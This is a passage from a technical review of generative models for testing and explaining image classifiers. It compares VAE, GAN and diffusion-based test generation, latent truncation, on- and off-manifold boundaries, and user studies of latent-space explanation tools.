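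### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

The programs in the 2022 study differ in both their search methods and their generators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model using the same search. A genetic algorithm adds random noise to a latent code, keeps the variants closest to being misclassified and recombines them until the classifier makes a mistake. It limits each latent coordinate to the range that occurred in training.

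They began with 100 codes per generator and task, and used only those whose decoded image the classifier labelled correctly. Two people then judged each mislabelled image, 364 people in all. These are the results for the larger of two initial step sizes, with the number of images in brackets:

| Task | Validity: VAE | GAN | Diffusion | Label preservation: VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
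| MNIST | 74% (73/99) | 70% (67/96) | 40% (35/87) | 49% (36/73) | 63% (42/67) | 34% (12/35) |
| SVHN | 39% (26/66) | 36% (30/83) | 23% (22/95) | 31% (8/26) | 50% (15/30) | 18% (4/22) |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% (12/39) | 32% (22/69) | 62% (54/87) | 33% (4/12) | 23% (5/22) | 69% (37/54) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100% (14/14) | 84% (71/85) | 94% (82/87) | 64% (9/14) | 32% (23/71) | 56% (46/82) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80% (20/25) | 87% (86/99) | 100% (73/73) | 75% (15/20) | 51% (44/86) | 86% (63/73) |

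With the VAE on MNIST, the classifier's label changed in 99 cases. People still saw the original digit in 36 of them and a different digit in 37, and the other 26 images were invalid or disputed. So only about a third of the changes were clear mistakes by the classifier, even on the easiest dataset. On CIFAR-10, 27 of the VAE's 39 label changes were on invalid or disputed images. People saw the original class in 4 of the others and a different class in 8.

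Disputed images count as failures in these validity rates, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella. They also cover only images that changed the classifier's label. Neighbours that stay close to $z_0$ and keep their label are probably valid more often, but viewers look most closely at those whose label changes.

The VAE's surprisingly good result on ImageNet comes from few images. It was the only generator that started from real test images, and its percentages cover only those the classifier still labelled correctly after reconstruction, which were 14 of 100 teddy bears and 25 of 100 pizzas. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of reconstructions on MNIST, 66% on SVHN and 39% on CIFAR-10, so the problem described in the previous section gets worse on the same datasets as validity does.

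The diffusion model, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, was best on CIFAR-10 and mostly good on ImageNet, but worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that adapting a model of colour images to greyscale may have hurt it on MNIST. They report that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts in their table, 37 and 5, give a factor of about seven. Both the GAN and the diffusion model started from random codes, so these results don't show how well either would generate neighbours of a given image.

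Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or label preservation across all the models. The comparison is weak, though, because the algorithm doubles the step whenever the search stalls, so a search that began with small steps could soon be taking large ones. For some models, the larger initial step coincided with lower validity or label preservation. The VAE's validity on CIFAR-10 fell from 53% to 31%, and the diffusion model's label preservation on SVHN fell from 58% to 18%.

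A newer diffusion method, HyNeA, appears to preserve labels better. For each image, it uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator's behaviour, with a penalty on changes to the pixels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that people still saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images, compared with 46% for the diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry. Weißl and colleagues had found 19% for Mimicry with their own raters. The new ratings came from only 20 people, whose agreement was modest, and the 46% is based on only four images. Like DeepJanus's images, HyNeA's are better evidence of the classifier's mistakes than of what lies between two classes.

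### Pulling codes towards the average

If unusual codes produce bad images, an obvious remedy is to make the codes less unusual. Truncation does this by moving each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the codes unchanged. Lower values usually make the images more typical and less varied, and as $\psi$ approaches 0, all codes decode to nearly the same image.

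Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation with StyleGAN2 generators. For each setting they mixed the codes of two classes, as Mimicry does, until they had 25 images that the classifier no longer assigned to the original class. Two people then decided whether each image was a valid example of that class, and settled disagreements by discussion. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between the accepted images:

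| $\psi$ | MNIST: accepted | Diversity | Fashion-MNIST: accepted | Diversity | CIFAR-10: accepted | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 92% | 0.240 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 96% | 0.236 | 52% | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 100% | 0.173 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 100% | 0.203 | 60% | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 96% | 0.166 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 100% | 0.170 | 64% | 0.338 |

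On MNIST, the acceptance rate rose from 44% (11 of 25 images) to 80% (20 of 25) at $\psi = 0.6$, while diversity fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Fisher's exact test gives $p \approx 0.02$ for this pair of settings, but 0.6 was the best of five truncated settings, so the real benefit is probably smaller. On CIFAR-10 the gain was four images, which could easily be chance, and on Fashion-MNIST there was hardly any room for improvement.

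The two judges were asked one question that covered both whether an image was valid and whether it kept its original label. A perfect 9 made from a 4 would count as a failure, just as a smudge would. So we can't tell whether truncation produced fewer smudges or fewer real changes of class, and only fewer smudges would clearly improve a picture of the boundary.

A bigger problem for explaining a particular input is that truncation moves the neighbours away from it. Write a neighbour's code as $w_0 + \delta$, where $w_0$ is the code of the input. Truncation turns it into

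$$\bar w + \psi\,(w_0 - \bar w) + \psi\,\delta.$$

Truncation shrinks the cloud of neighbours by the factor $\psi$ and moves its centre by $(1-\psi)\lVert w_0 - \bar w\rVert$ towards the average code. In a ten-dimensional latent space with a standard normal prior, a typical code is 3.2 from the average, so $\psi = 0.6$ moves the centre by about 1.3. If the boundary is flat and lies 2 units from the input, on the side directly opposite the average, a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 has 2.3% of its points beyond the boundary before truncation and about three in a hundred million after. If the boundary is instead 2 units from the input in the direction of the average, the share rises to 11%, and the input seems much closer to the boundary than it is.

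Unusual inputs move furthest, and the classifier often gets them wrong. Replacing $\bar w$ with $w_0$ in the formula would keep the cloud centred on the input, but that is the same as choosing a narrower cloud.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that gradually lowers $\psi$ for each code and stops once the image passes an automatic screen. On MNIST it needed 161 starting codes to find its 25 images, compared with 504 without truncation. The acceptance rate was 60% and diversity was 0.252, higher than with any fixed setting. The adaptive version didn't raise the acceptance rate on the other two datasets, where it was 88% for Fashion-MNIST and 52% for CIFAR-10. Truncating each code as little as possible is still better for explanations because it moves the neighbours less.

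Even mild truncation can by itself change the label the classifier gives. In one example, truncation at $\psi = 0.55$ turned an image that people had rejected into a valid digit, but the classifier, which had given the original image the intended label, misclassified the truncated one. A program that truncates its neighbours should therefore run the classifier again on the truncated image and show that image, not the original.

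### Short steps towards real examples

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the neighbours close to the input by taking one short step towards a real example of another class. Their program, LATTE, follows from a picture of latent space in which each class has a dense core, where the classifier is confident, and the regions between the cores are uncertain. The search doesn't aim at the cores themselves. It works as follows:

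1. Encode the input: $z_0 = E(x)$.
2. Choose another class at random and a random example $a$ from it, called an anchor.
3. Move three tenths of the way to the anchor: $z = z_0 + 0.3\,\bigl(E(a) - z_0\bigr)$.
4. Replace each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512, decode the result and query the classifier.

The last step uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose decoder works only with entries from such a list. Each part of the code is therefore one the decoder was trained on, though the combination may be new. The path resembles the start of one of Zeng and colleagues' morphs, but LATTE repeats the step with thousands of anchors, so it explores many directions around the input.

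Duan and colleagues started from 100 correctly classified images per classifier and compared LATTE with Mimicry and Sinvad. They measured "semantic drift", the distance between the original and the generated image in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. It is 0 when the features point in the same direction:

| Dataset (classifier) | Label changes: LATTE | Mimicry | Sinvad | Drift: LATTE | Mimicry | Sinvad |
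|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet-4) | 2,982 | 2,451 | 322 | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 5,513 | 4,287 | 684 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 6,137 | 5,614 | 942 | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.093 |

LATTE found at least one label change for every input, while Sinvad found one for 29% to 44% of them, depending on the classifier. The label-change counts are hard to convert to rates because the paper describes the budget both as 10,000 images per input and as 10,000 in total. For another MNIST classifier, it also reports 2,875 label changes in the main comparison but over 4,300 in a later test at the same step length.

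A longer step produces more label changes, but the gain levels off after three or four tenths of the way to the anchor, while drift keeps rising. Duan and colleagues therefore chose three tenths as the default. They set the maximum at five tenths, where drift reached about 0.29 on MNIST, because images from longer steps increasingly resembled the anchor.

Low drift doesn't show that the images are valid or that they preserve their labels. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 changes only a few pixels and may barely affect DINOv2's features, but it turns the digit into a 9. Duan and colleagues count any change in the classifier's answer as a failure, and they didn't have anyone judge the images. Their thousands of label changes may therefore include correct answers, real mistakes and unreadable smudges in unknown proportions.

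## Parts of the boundary the generator does not show

Even if the classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the original and people recognise every neighbour, the display contains only images that the decoder can produce. Outside that set, the boundary may run very close to the input, and it may also run through realistic images that the decoder never learned to make.

### Much closer than the picture suggests

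The three-pixel classifier outputs "A" when $x_1 + 5x_3 > 1$, and the decoder always makes the third pixel black. The classifier labels the input $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ "B". On the latent plane, the boundary is 0.5 away, because the first pixel has to rise from 0.5 to 1. In the full space, the nearest boundary point is only $0.5/\sqrt{1^2+5^2} \approx 0.1$ away, almost entirely in the direction of the third pixel.

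Near the input, the images from a decoder with ten latent dimensions form a roughly flat ten-dimensional slice through the 784-dimensional pixel space. As with planes through latent space, a boundary at a random angle to the slice appears farther away than it is, here typically by a factor of $\sqrt{784/10}$, or about nine.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They made a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. They attacked 1,000 test images by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and stopped as soon as the label changed. For each altered image, they then searched for the closest letter their drawing program could produce. It was almost always the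 original letter, so the attacks had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold, and even a perfect decoder couldn't have shown them. They found similar results for handwritten digits, where they had to estimate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

They also looked for errors on the manifold, by searching for a small latent step $\zeta$ that solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(D(z_0+\zeta)),\,y\bigr) \quad\text{with}\quad |\zeta_j| \le 0.3 \text{ for every } j,$$

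where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss for the true label $y$. For digits and clothes they trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a 5 was less likely to turn into a real 6 on the way. Errors of this kind exist, but they were much harder to find. They also look different. The pixel attacks resemble random noise, while the latent ones remove the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

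Stutz and colleagues trained the same network on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. With larger sets, the test error fell and the latent attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of the pixel attacks barely changed. Against simple fully connected networks, the pixel attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images whatever the test error. An engineer who compared latent displays before and after adding training data might therefore see the single-coloured area grow and wrongly conclude that the classifier had become robust.

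Stutz and colleagues explain the right angles by arguing that training brings the loss close to zero on realistic examples, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold and its gradient has to point away from it. This is convincing for a typical, correctly classified digit, but less so for a misread 4, where the loss is high and falls as the image becomes a clearer 4. Latent displays are mostly used for inputs like the misread 4, but the experiment attacked test images in general, not these in particular.

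Newer measurements suggest that the missing part of the boundary is enormous. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. One standard CIFAR-10 network got 94.8% of ordinary test images right, but an attacker could make it misclassify every one of them by changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range. To sample the images it confidently called "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many directions the samples varied in, using the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of their covariance matrix:

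$$d = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $n$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $n$. For real photographs of one class, $d$ was about 10. For the network's own high-confidence images, which looked like noise, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Even for the most robust of the 18 networks in the study, $d$ was about 250.

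The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the sampling method. Random noise already varies in every direction, and the search stopped at the first image that passed the threshold, so the samples kept most of their initial noise. This also means that almost any noise image is close to one that the classifier confidently labels "cat". A decoder with 16 latent dimensions can show at most a 16-dimensional slice of the region containing such "cat" images.

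Ordinary robustness tests, by contrast, miss errors on the manifold. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), these errors are also easy to exploit, and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, neglects them. A classifier can therefore withstand pixel noise and still misclassify a slightly unusual 4.

It makes sense to run both kinds of search and report both distances in pixel units. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* explains that an adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A label change in latent space also gives an upper bound, but neither gives a lower bound. Strong attacks usually need the classifier's derivatives. Without them, one can prepare the attack on a different network and hope that it transfers, but on images of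 digits and clothes, Stutz and colleagues saw success rates fall in some cases from 80% or more to 10% or less.

### Realistic images that the decoder leaves out

Decoders leave out some realistic images as well as noise. An autoencoder is trained to minimise average error, so a kind of example that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes little, and the decoder can reach a low error without learning to draw it. If the classifier was trained on the same data, the examples missing from the decoder's output are also the ones that were rarest in the classifier's training. Boot-shaped sandals might be one example. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists missing objects and inherited biases among the known problems of generated explanations, and avoids generating images.

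Correlations in the training data cause a different problem. Suppose someone stamps a small white square in the corner of some shoe photographs. One classifier tells sandals from boots by the square alone, with "sandal" meaning that the square is present, and another uses only the shape. We start from a photograph of a boot without a square and explain both classifiers with a decoder that reproduces its own training data perfectly:

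| Where the square appears in the decoder's training data | Display for the classifier that uses the square | Display for the classifier that uses the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Every neighbour gets the label "boot" | The label changes with the shape |
| On every sandal and no boot | The label changes as shape and square change together | The label changes as shape and square change together |
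| On a random half of each class | The label changes with the square | The label changes with the shape |

Only a decoder trained on the third arrangement shows what each classifier uses. If the training data contains no squares, a viewer would think the faulty classifier is very confident about boots. If every sandal has a square, the classifiers' displays can be identical.

Real data is often close to the middle row. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that methods which follow a single latent direction may change hair colour and apparent gender at the same time. If a broader collection than the classifier's exists, training the autoencoder on it would help with both missing examples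 and correlations.

### Does an explanation have to look real?

Some researchers regard the restriction to realistic images as the method's main strength, and others as its main fault. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), who are critical of generators, give one of the clearest examples in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They took a handwritten 9 that a simple network classified correctly and used several methods to alter it so that the network would classify it as a 7. A plain search in pixel space, which keeps the change small, produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original, yet the network classified it as a 7 with very high confidence. REVISE, a method by Joshi and colleagues that searches a VAE's latent space, produced an image that looks like a 7.

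The plain search shows that the network is fragile, but not which shapes the network associates with a 7. This is the best argument for realism, because people can only interpret changes they can see and name. Cao and colleagues likewise value generators because they keep images within the data distribution and avoid adversarial artefacts.

Using a generator doesn't always prevent such artefacts. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) at first rewarded their generator for staying close to the original image. It learned to add invisible noise that changed the label, so they had to replace that part of the training objective.

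The results of Stutz and colleagues also support using realistic samples. They found that errors on the manifold become rarer as test error falls, so realistic neighbours probably show the kinds of mistake the classifier will make in ordinary use. A shop that sorts its own product photographs, for example, has little reason to worry about noise that only an attacker would add.

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) pursue realism to the point of leaving out the classifier. Their method takes one set of images of healthy people and one of patients, separates the features that both sets share from those particular to each, and swaps only the particular ones. They present independence from the classifier's biases as an advantage, which it is for seeing what a disease looks like, but someone who wants to explain a classifier needs to see those biases.

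Altmeyer and colleagues make the opposite case. A generator, they argue, takes over the work of learning what the data looks like, so an explanation may be convincing because of what the generator knows. They call an explanation faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier itself has learned about the target class. To measure this, they draw samples from the classifier, starting from random noise and repeating the step

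$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla E(x_j) + \epsilon\, r_j,$$

where the energy $E$ is the negative of the target class's score and $r_j$ is fresh random noise. An explanation's "unfaithfulness" is its average distance from these samples, and its "implausibility" is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

Their own method, ECCCo, uses no generator. It searches for an input that gets the target label, stays fairly close to the original, has low energy and leaves the classifier with few plausible alternative labels. They compared it with REVISE on records of Californian housing, using two classifiers. One was an ensemble of ordinary networks. The other was an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to model the inputs as well as to classify them. Lower is better in both columns:

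| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

The critics' best evidence is the implausibility of REVISE's records. It is almost the same for both classifiers, 0.58 and 0.59, while the implausibility of ECCCo's records falls from 1.94 to 0.69 when the classifier has learned more about the data. Someone who looked only at REVISE's records could not tell which classifier had learned what realistic records look like. The plain search doesn't distinguish the classifiers well either, since its results stay near the original record.

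The unfaithfulness scores are less persuasive. ECCCo has a built-in advantage because it minimises the same energy that steers the samples it is judged against. On MNIST the scores are also nearly equal, with ECCCo at 0.243 and REVISE at 0.248 for the simple network, and both at 0.248 for a convolutional one. If the samples drawn from these networks look like noise, as those of Salvatore and colleagues did, every legible digit is about equally far from them. An explanation that was perfectly faithful in this sense would also look like noise. The viewer would learn something true about the classifier from it, but not which change to a 4 would turn its label into 9.

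*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical argument for doing without a generator. An auditor of a tumour detector wants to know whether a small, medically meaningless change can make it label a scan "tumour", and a generator that draws only plausible tumours would hide that. Given a healthy-looking scan, the method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and identifies a minimal set of its pixels that is enough for that label when everything else is blacked out. It then moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan towards the values of those pixels, in growing steps, until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

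They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and report that their images stayed closer to the originals than images from generators did. That comparison favours their method, because an autoencoder slightly alters the whole image when it reconstructs it. Their method also depends on classifying partly blacked-out scans to select pixels, and those scans are as unlike the training data as LIME's half-grey images.

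Chowdhury and colleagues try to combine the two aims by moving through the classifier's own features. In its last layer, the boundary between classes $s$ and $t$ is flat, so there is an exact formula for crossing it. With $w$ and $b$ for the differences between the two classes' weights and offsets, the features $z$ of an input move to

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The features reach the boundary at $k = 0.5$, and at $k = 1$ they are as far beyond it as they were in front of it. (The printed formula divides by $\lVert w\rVert$ only once, which would put the boundary at a different $k$.) This sets the direction without using a generator. But a trained network must still turn the features back into an image, and because it is trained partly to produce realistic images, it may add details that the classifier doesn't use.

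Another option is to change the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) warns that plausible explanations can exist for models that are highly vulnerable to adversarial changes, and proposes using counterfactuals during training so that the model learns more meaningful explanations. This may produce a better classifier, but it doesn't explain the one already in use.

For classified neighbourhoods, we think the choice of neighbours should depend on the question. Realistic neighbours are right for finding out which sandals a shop's classifier will misfile, but unsuitable for finding out whether it has learned what a sandal is, because the decoder draws a good sandal either way.

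### Separating the generator from the classifier

One test is to keep the generator fixed and change the classifier, as Joshi and colleagues did with their two hair-colour classifiers and Altmeyer and colleagues did with REVISE. An extreme version replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that an explanation explains nothing about the model if it stays the same after the weights are randomised.

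A classified neighbourhood passes this test too easily, since a random classifier will almost certainly colour the images differently. But the images stay the same, and they influence what viewers conclude, so the test should check whether those conclusions change. If people shown a random classifier's display still say that the classifier relies on the open top of a 4, they got the idea from the decoder.

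The reverse test keeps the classifier fixed and changes the generator. Maryam and colleagues used a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on the same classifiers, but they counted valid images and did not check whether the same features emerged with all three. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *GRAIL*, which uses time series such as heartbeats instead of images. It divides a signal into meaningful regions, replaces some of them with generated versions, and credits each region according to how much the classifier's output changes. They measure faithfulness as the rank correlation between the regions' credit and the classifier's response when each region is removed.

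The result depends on what replaces the removed region, a realistic generated substitute or a neutral filler. On artificial signals, GRAIL scored 0.872 with generated substitutes and −0.184 with neutral filler. Integrated gradients, a standard method that uses no generator, scored −0.288 and 0.568 respectively. Each method did well on only one version of the test, so a single score would have been misleading.

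Menadjiev and colleagues then tried three generators on 40 artificial signals:

| Generator | Faithfulness, generated replacements | Faithfulness, spliced replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (a statistical model of smooth curves) | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| VAE | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The more expressive generators scored higher with spliced replacements and lower with generated ones. The diffusion model's 0.430 may be too low, because the model was so slow that the researchers gave it an eighth of the computing budget. They think the learned generators produce replacements that increasingly resemble spliced ones. A more powerful generator can then raise measured faithfulness while blurring the difference between the two tests that made the score meaningful. The two columns alone don't prove this, since a rising score could also mean that the explanations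 got better. But they show that the choice of generator can reverse a ranking even when the classifier stays the same.

In a direct check of the Gaussian process, real signals did not fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should have, even for the heartbeats, where its explanations scored well for faithfulness. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the generator is accurate.

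For images, one could train several autoencoders with different architectures and check whether the same feature changes at the boundary in all of them. Their training data should also differ. If every sandal in all their training sets had a white square on it, the autoencoders would give the same result without revealing which feature the classifier uses.

Planting a shortcut provides a known answer to compare with. Vlassopoulos and colleagues did this with drawn flowers. Menadjiev and colleagues gave a classifier three extra numbers with each signal: one that revealed the class, one that was informative and one that was irrelevant. GRAIL gave them average credits of 0.501, 0.390 and 0.063, which is the right order, and only the last was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a good check of how GRAIL assigns credit, but it doesn't test the signal generator, which doesn't have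 to produce these numbers. The white square would be a harder test because the decoder has to draw it.

Bender and colleagues looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. Their classifier distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in photographs. They edited one learned feature at a time, decoded the result and kept the edits that changed the label and were shown to have changed the intended feature. They found graffiti, a shortcut for freight cars that other researchers had already reported, and a new shortcut, rail tracks, with 40 confirmed label changes. The edited pictures also showed that the feature automatically named "tracks" represents a view straight down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

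They then retrained the classifier to ignore the tracks. Its accuracy, averaged over both types of car with and without tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of its errors. If the tracks had been only a quirk of the decoder, this retraining should not have helped. The gain is small and comes from one round of retraining. A control in which the classifier learns to ignore a feature the method had ranked as unimportant would make the result more convincing.

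## What people learn from the pictures

A display can leave people with a wrong idea of the classifier even if its labels are correct and its images are recognisable. Only user tests can show whether this happens, and few exist. The most direct evidence comes from LAPEX, the program for exploring a classifier through a β-VAE.

### LAPEX against a static plot

Vanbrabant and colleagues recruited 16 researchers from their own institute, all with a background in computing. Each participant used two interfaces, LAPEX and a static t-SNE scatter plot of real images. Those who used LAPEX on MNIST used the static plot on Fashion-MNIST, and vice versa, and half of them started with LAPEX. Sessions took 98 minutes on average and included four main tasks:

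1. Outline the boundary between 1s and 7s, or between coats and pullovers, and explain why it lies there.
2. Find an image that the classifier labels 7 (or coat), and write down the smallest changes that would make it a 9 (or a bag).
3. Rank three pairs of classes by similarity.
4. Say how far to trust the classifier in three regions of the plot.

The clearest gain was on the second task, where the average score rose from 63% with the static plot to 90% with LAPEX. Ten of the 16 participants said the most useful difference between the interfaces was morphing one image into another.

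The size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 52 percentage points. The standardised effect (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the participants' differences) was 0.63. With 16 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.75, but only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.63. The p-value was about 0.03, which is above the threshold of 0.0125 that a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would require.

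It is also unclear how much the task measures knowledge of the classifier. Someone who has never used the classifier could say that a 7 becomes a 9 when its top closes into a loop. LAPEX's slider shows that change in decoded images, so it may have raised participants' scores by helping them describe the shapes. A stricter test would apply participants' suggested changes to real images and check whether the classifier's label changes.

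On the boundary task, scores with LAPEX and the static t-SNE plot did not differ significantly, yet Vanbrabant and colleagues write in their guidelines for developers that participants did better with the static plot. They did find a difference in confidence. The eight people who used the static plot second had a median confidence in their answers of 5 out of 5 with it, compared with 4 with LAPEX. Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute this to t-SNE's clearer clusters, which they warn can make people overconfident. The comparison was also uneven, because the t-SNE plot arranged images by the activations of the classifier's output layer, which naturally separates the classes, while LAPEX arranged them by their VAE codes.

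On the similarity task, the interface made no significant difference, but the dataset did. The median score was 0.75 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.375 on MNIST. Because every participant used a different dataset with each interface, such differences add noise to all the comparisons.

People who started with LAPEX missed having its morphing when they moved to the static plot, and they rated the plot lower for trust than people who had used the plot first. Vanbrabant and colleagues conclude that developers should offer all the generative displays from the start. But this finding is about preference, and the fourth task shows a danger in following it.

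### Trusting an empty region

One of the three regions in the fourth task contained overlapping classes, another contained a single clear class, and the third contained no real data. The static plot leaves the third region blank, while LAPEX fills it with generated images and the classifier's labels for them, which are often confident.

Nine of the 16 participants ranked the empty region as more trustworthy with LAPEX than with the static plot. Five moved it above the region of overlapping classes, and four moved it above the region with a single class. According to Vanbrabant and colleagues, participants relied on the classifier's label and confidence and didn't distinguish real images from generated ones. One participant said the grid "helped reduce the uncertainty" about the empty space.

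Five of these changes are defensible. If the images generated in the empty region clearly show coats and the classifier labels them as coats, it is probably right, whereas it is more likely to make mistakes where real classes overlap. Trusting the empty region more than one full of real examples of a single class is harder to justify. A VAE's decoder can turn even codes far from any real example into familiar-looking images, so clear pictures in an empty region don't show how the classifier would treat the unusual real items that might belong there.

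Vanbrabant and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Make generated images look visibly different from real ones.
- Show how much real data lies nearby, for example by the density of training codes or the distance to the nearest real example.
- Keep the scatter plot of real data in view.
- Indicate how reliable the reconstruction is, with an estimate of its uncertainty.
- Restrict movement through the latent space to regions with enough data.

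They haven't tested whether these remedies work. A written notice probably isn't enough, because LAPEX's tooltips already told participants that the images were generated, and the interface showed the nearest real images beside the one under the cursor. Fading the grid's colours with distance from real data seems more promising. In the version they tested, colour strength depended only on the classifier's confidence, so a region with no real data could be coloured as strongly as one with plenty.

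### Confidence in a wrong diagnosis

A survey completed by 156 users of the skin-lesion system found a similar problem. About a quarter of them had studied medicine or dermatology. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021) first reported the survey.

Each of the ten questions began with an unlabelled lesion. Participants chose between two diagnoses with the help of two exemplars and two counter-exemplars. They then saw another lesion with the classifier's diagnosis and rated their confidence in that diagnosis from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the explanation.

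Participants chose the right diagnosis 82% of the time, and those with medical training 91% of the time. Nobody did this task without the generated images, so the survey can't show how much the images helped. Even people without medical training could get some answers right by matching the lesion to the most similar picture.

Participants' average confidence in the classifier rose from 67.7% to 77.1% after they saw the explanations. This rise was mostly appropriate, because the classifier was right in nine of the ten questions. In the sixth question, however, the researchers deliberately included a misclassified lesion. Participants were rightly least confident about this diagnosis at first, at 53.1%, but the explanation raised their confidence by 21.95%, more than for any other question.

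Users' confidence rose more for a wrong diagnosis than for correct ones, when an explanation should do the opposite. This is a serious weakness of exemplars. They all share the classifier's label, so when the diagnosis is wrong, the user sees several convincing pictures of the wrong disease. The result comes from only one lesion, so the exact size of the rise means little. Metta and colleagues present the increase in average confidence as a benefit in their 2024 article, but the average doesn't show the difference between correct and wrong diagnoses.

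Participants with medical training became more cautious afterwards, although nobody had told them about the error. Their average confidence was 78% for the first five questions, 56% for the sixth and 64% for the last four. For all participants, the figures were 69%, 60% and 67%. Metta and colleagues conclude that experts lose trust after bad advice. This is plausible, but the last four questions showed different lesions, which may have been harder for the experts to judge.

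The 2024 article also claims that experts gained confidence from detailed, technical explanations, and that laypeople gained it from simpler visual ones. The survey can't support this because all participants received the same kind of explanation.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 undergraduates and five kinds of explanation. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person had a high income.

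One of the explanations was a path across the decision boundary, constructed as follows:

1. Make 10,000 altered versions of the input by replacing words or values at random.
2. From the versions that get the opposite answer, choose the one with the fewest edits.
3. Apply these edits one at a time, always choosing the one that changes the classifier's score least.
4. Show the steps with their scores, or only the last four if the path is longer.

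The method uses no decoder, so the experiment tests whether boundary paths help people, not whether generated neighbours do.

Participants took one of two tests, or both. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its true label and the classifier's answer, and predicted the classifier's answer for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. Correct and incorrect answers by the classifier were equally common, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the true label.

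The boundary path had no clear effect in any comparison. The table groups the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test. The starting accuracy is the average for all five methods:

| Responses | Accuracy without explanations | Change with the boundary path | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | −1.9 points | ±13.3 |
| Census records | 70.7% | +5.3 points | ±10.1 |
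| Forward test | 69.7% | −0.9 points | ±11.9 |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +2.5 points | ±11.6 |

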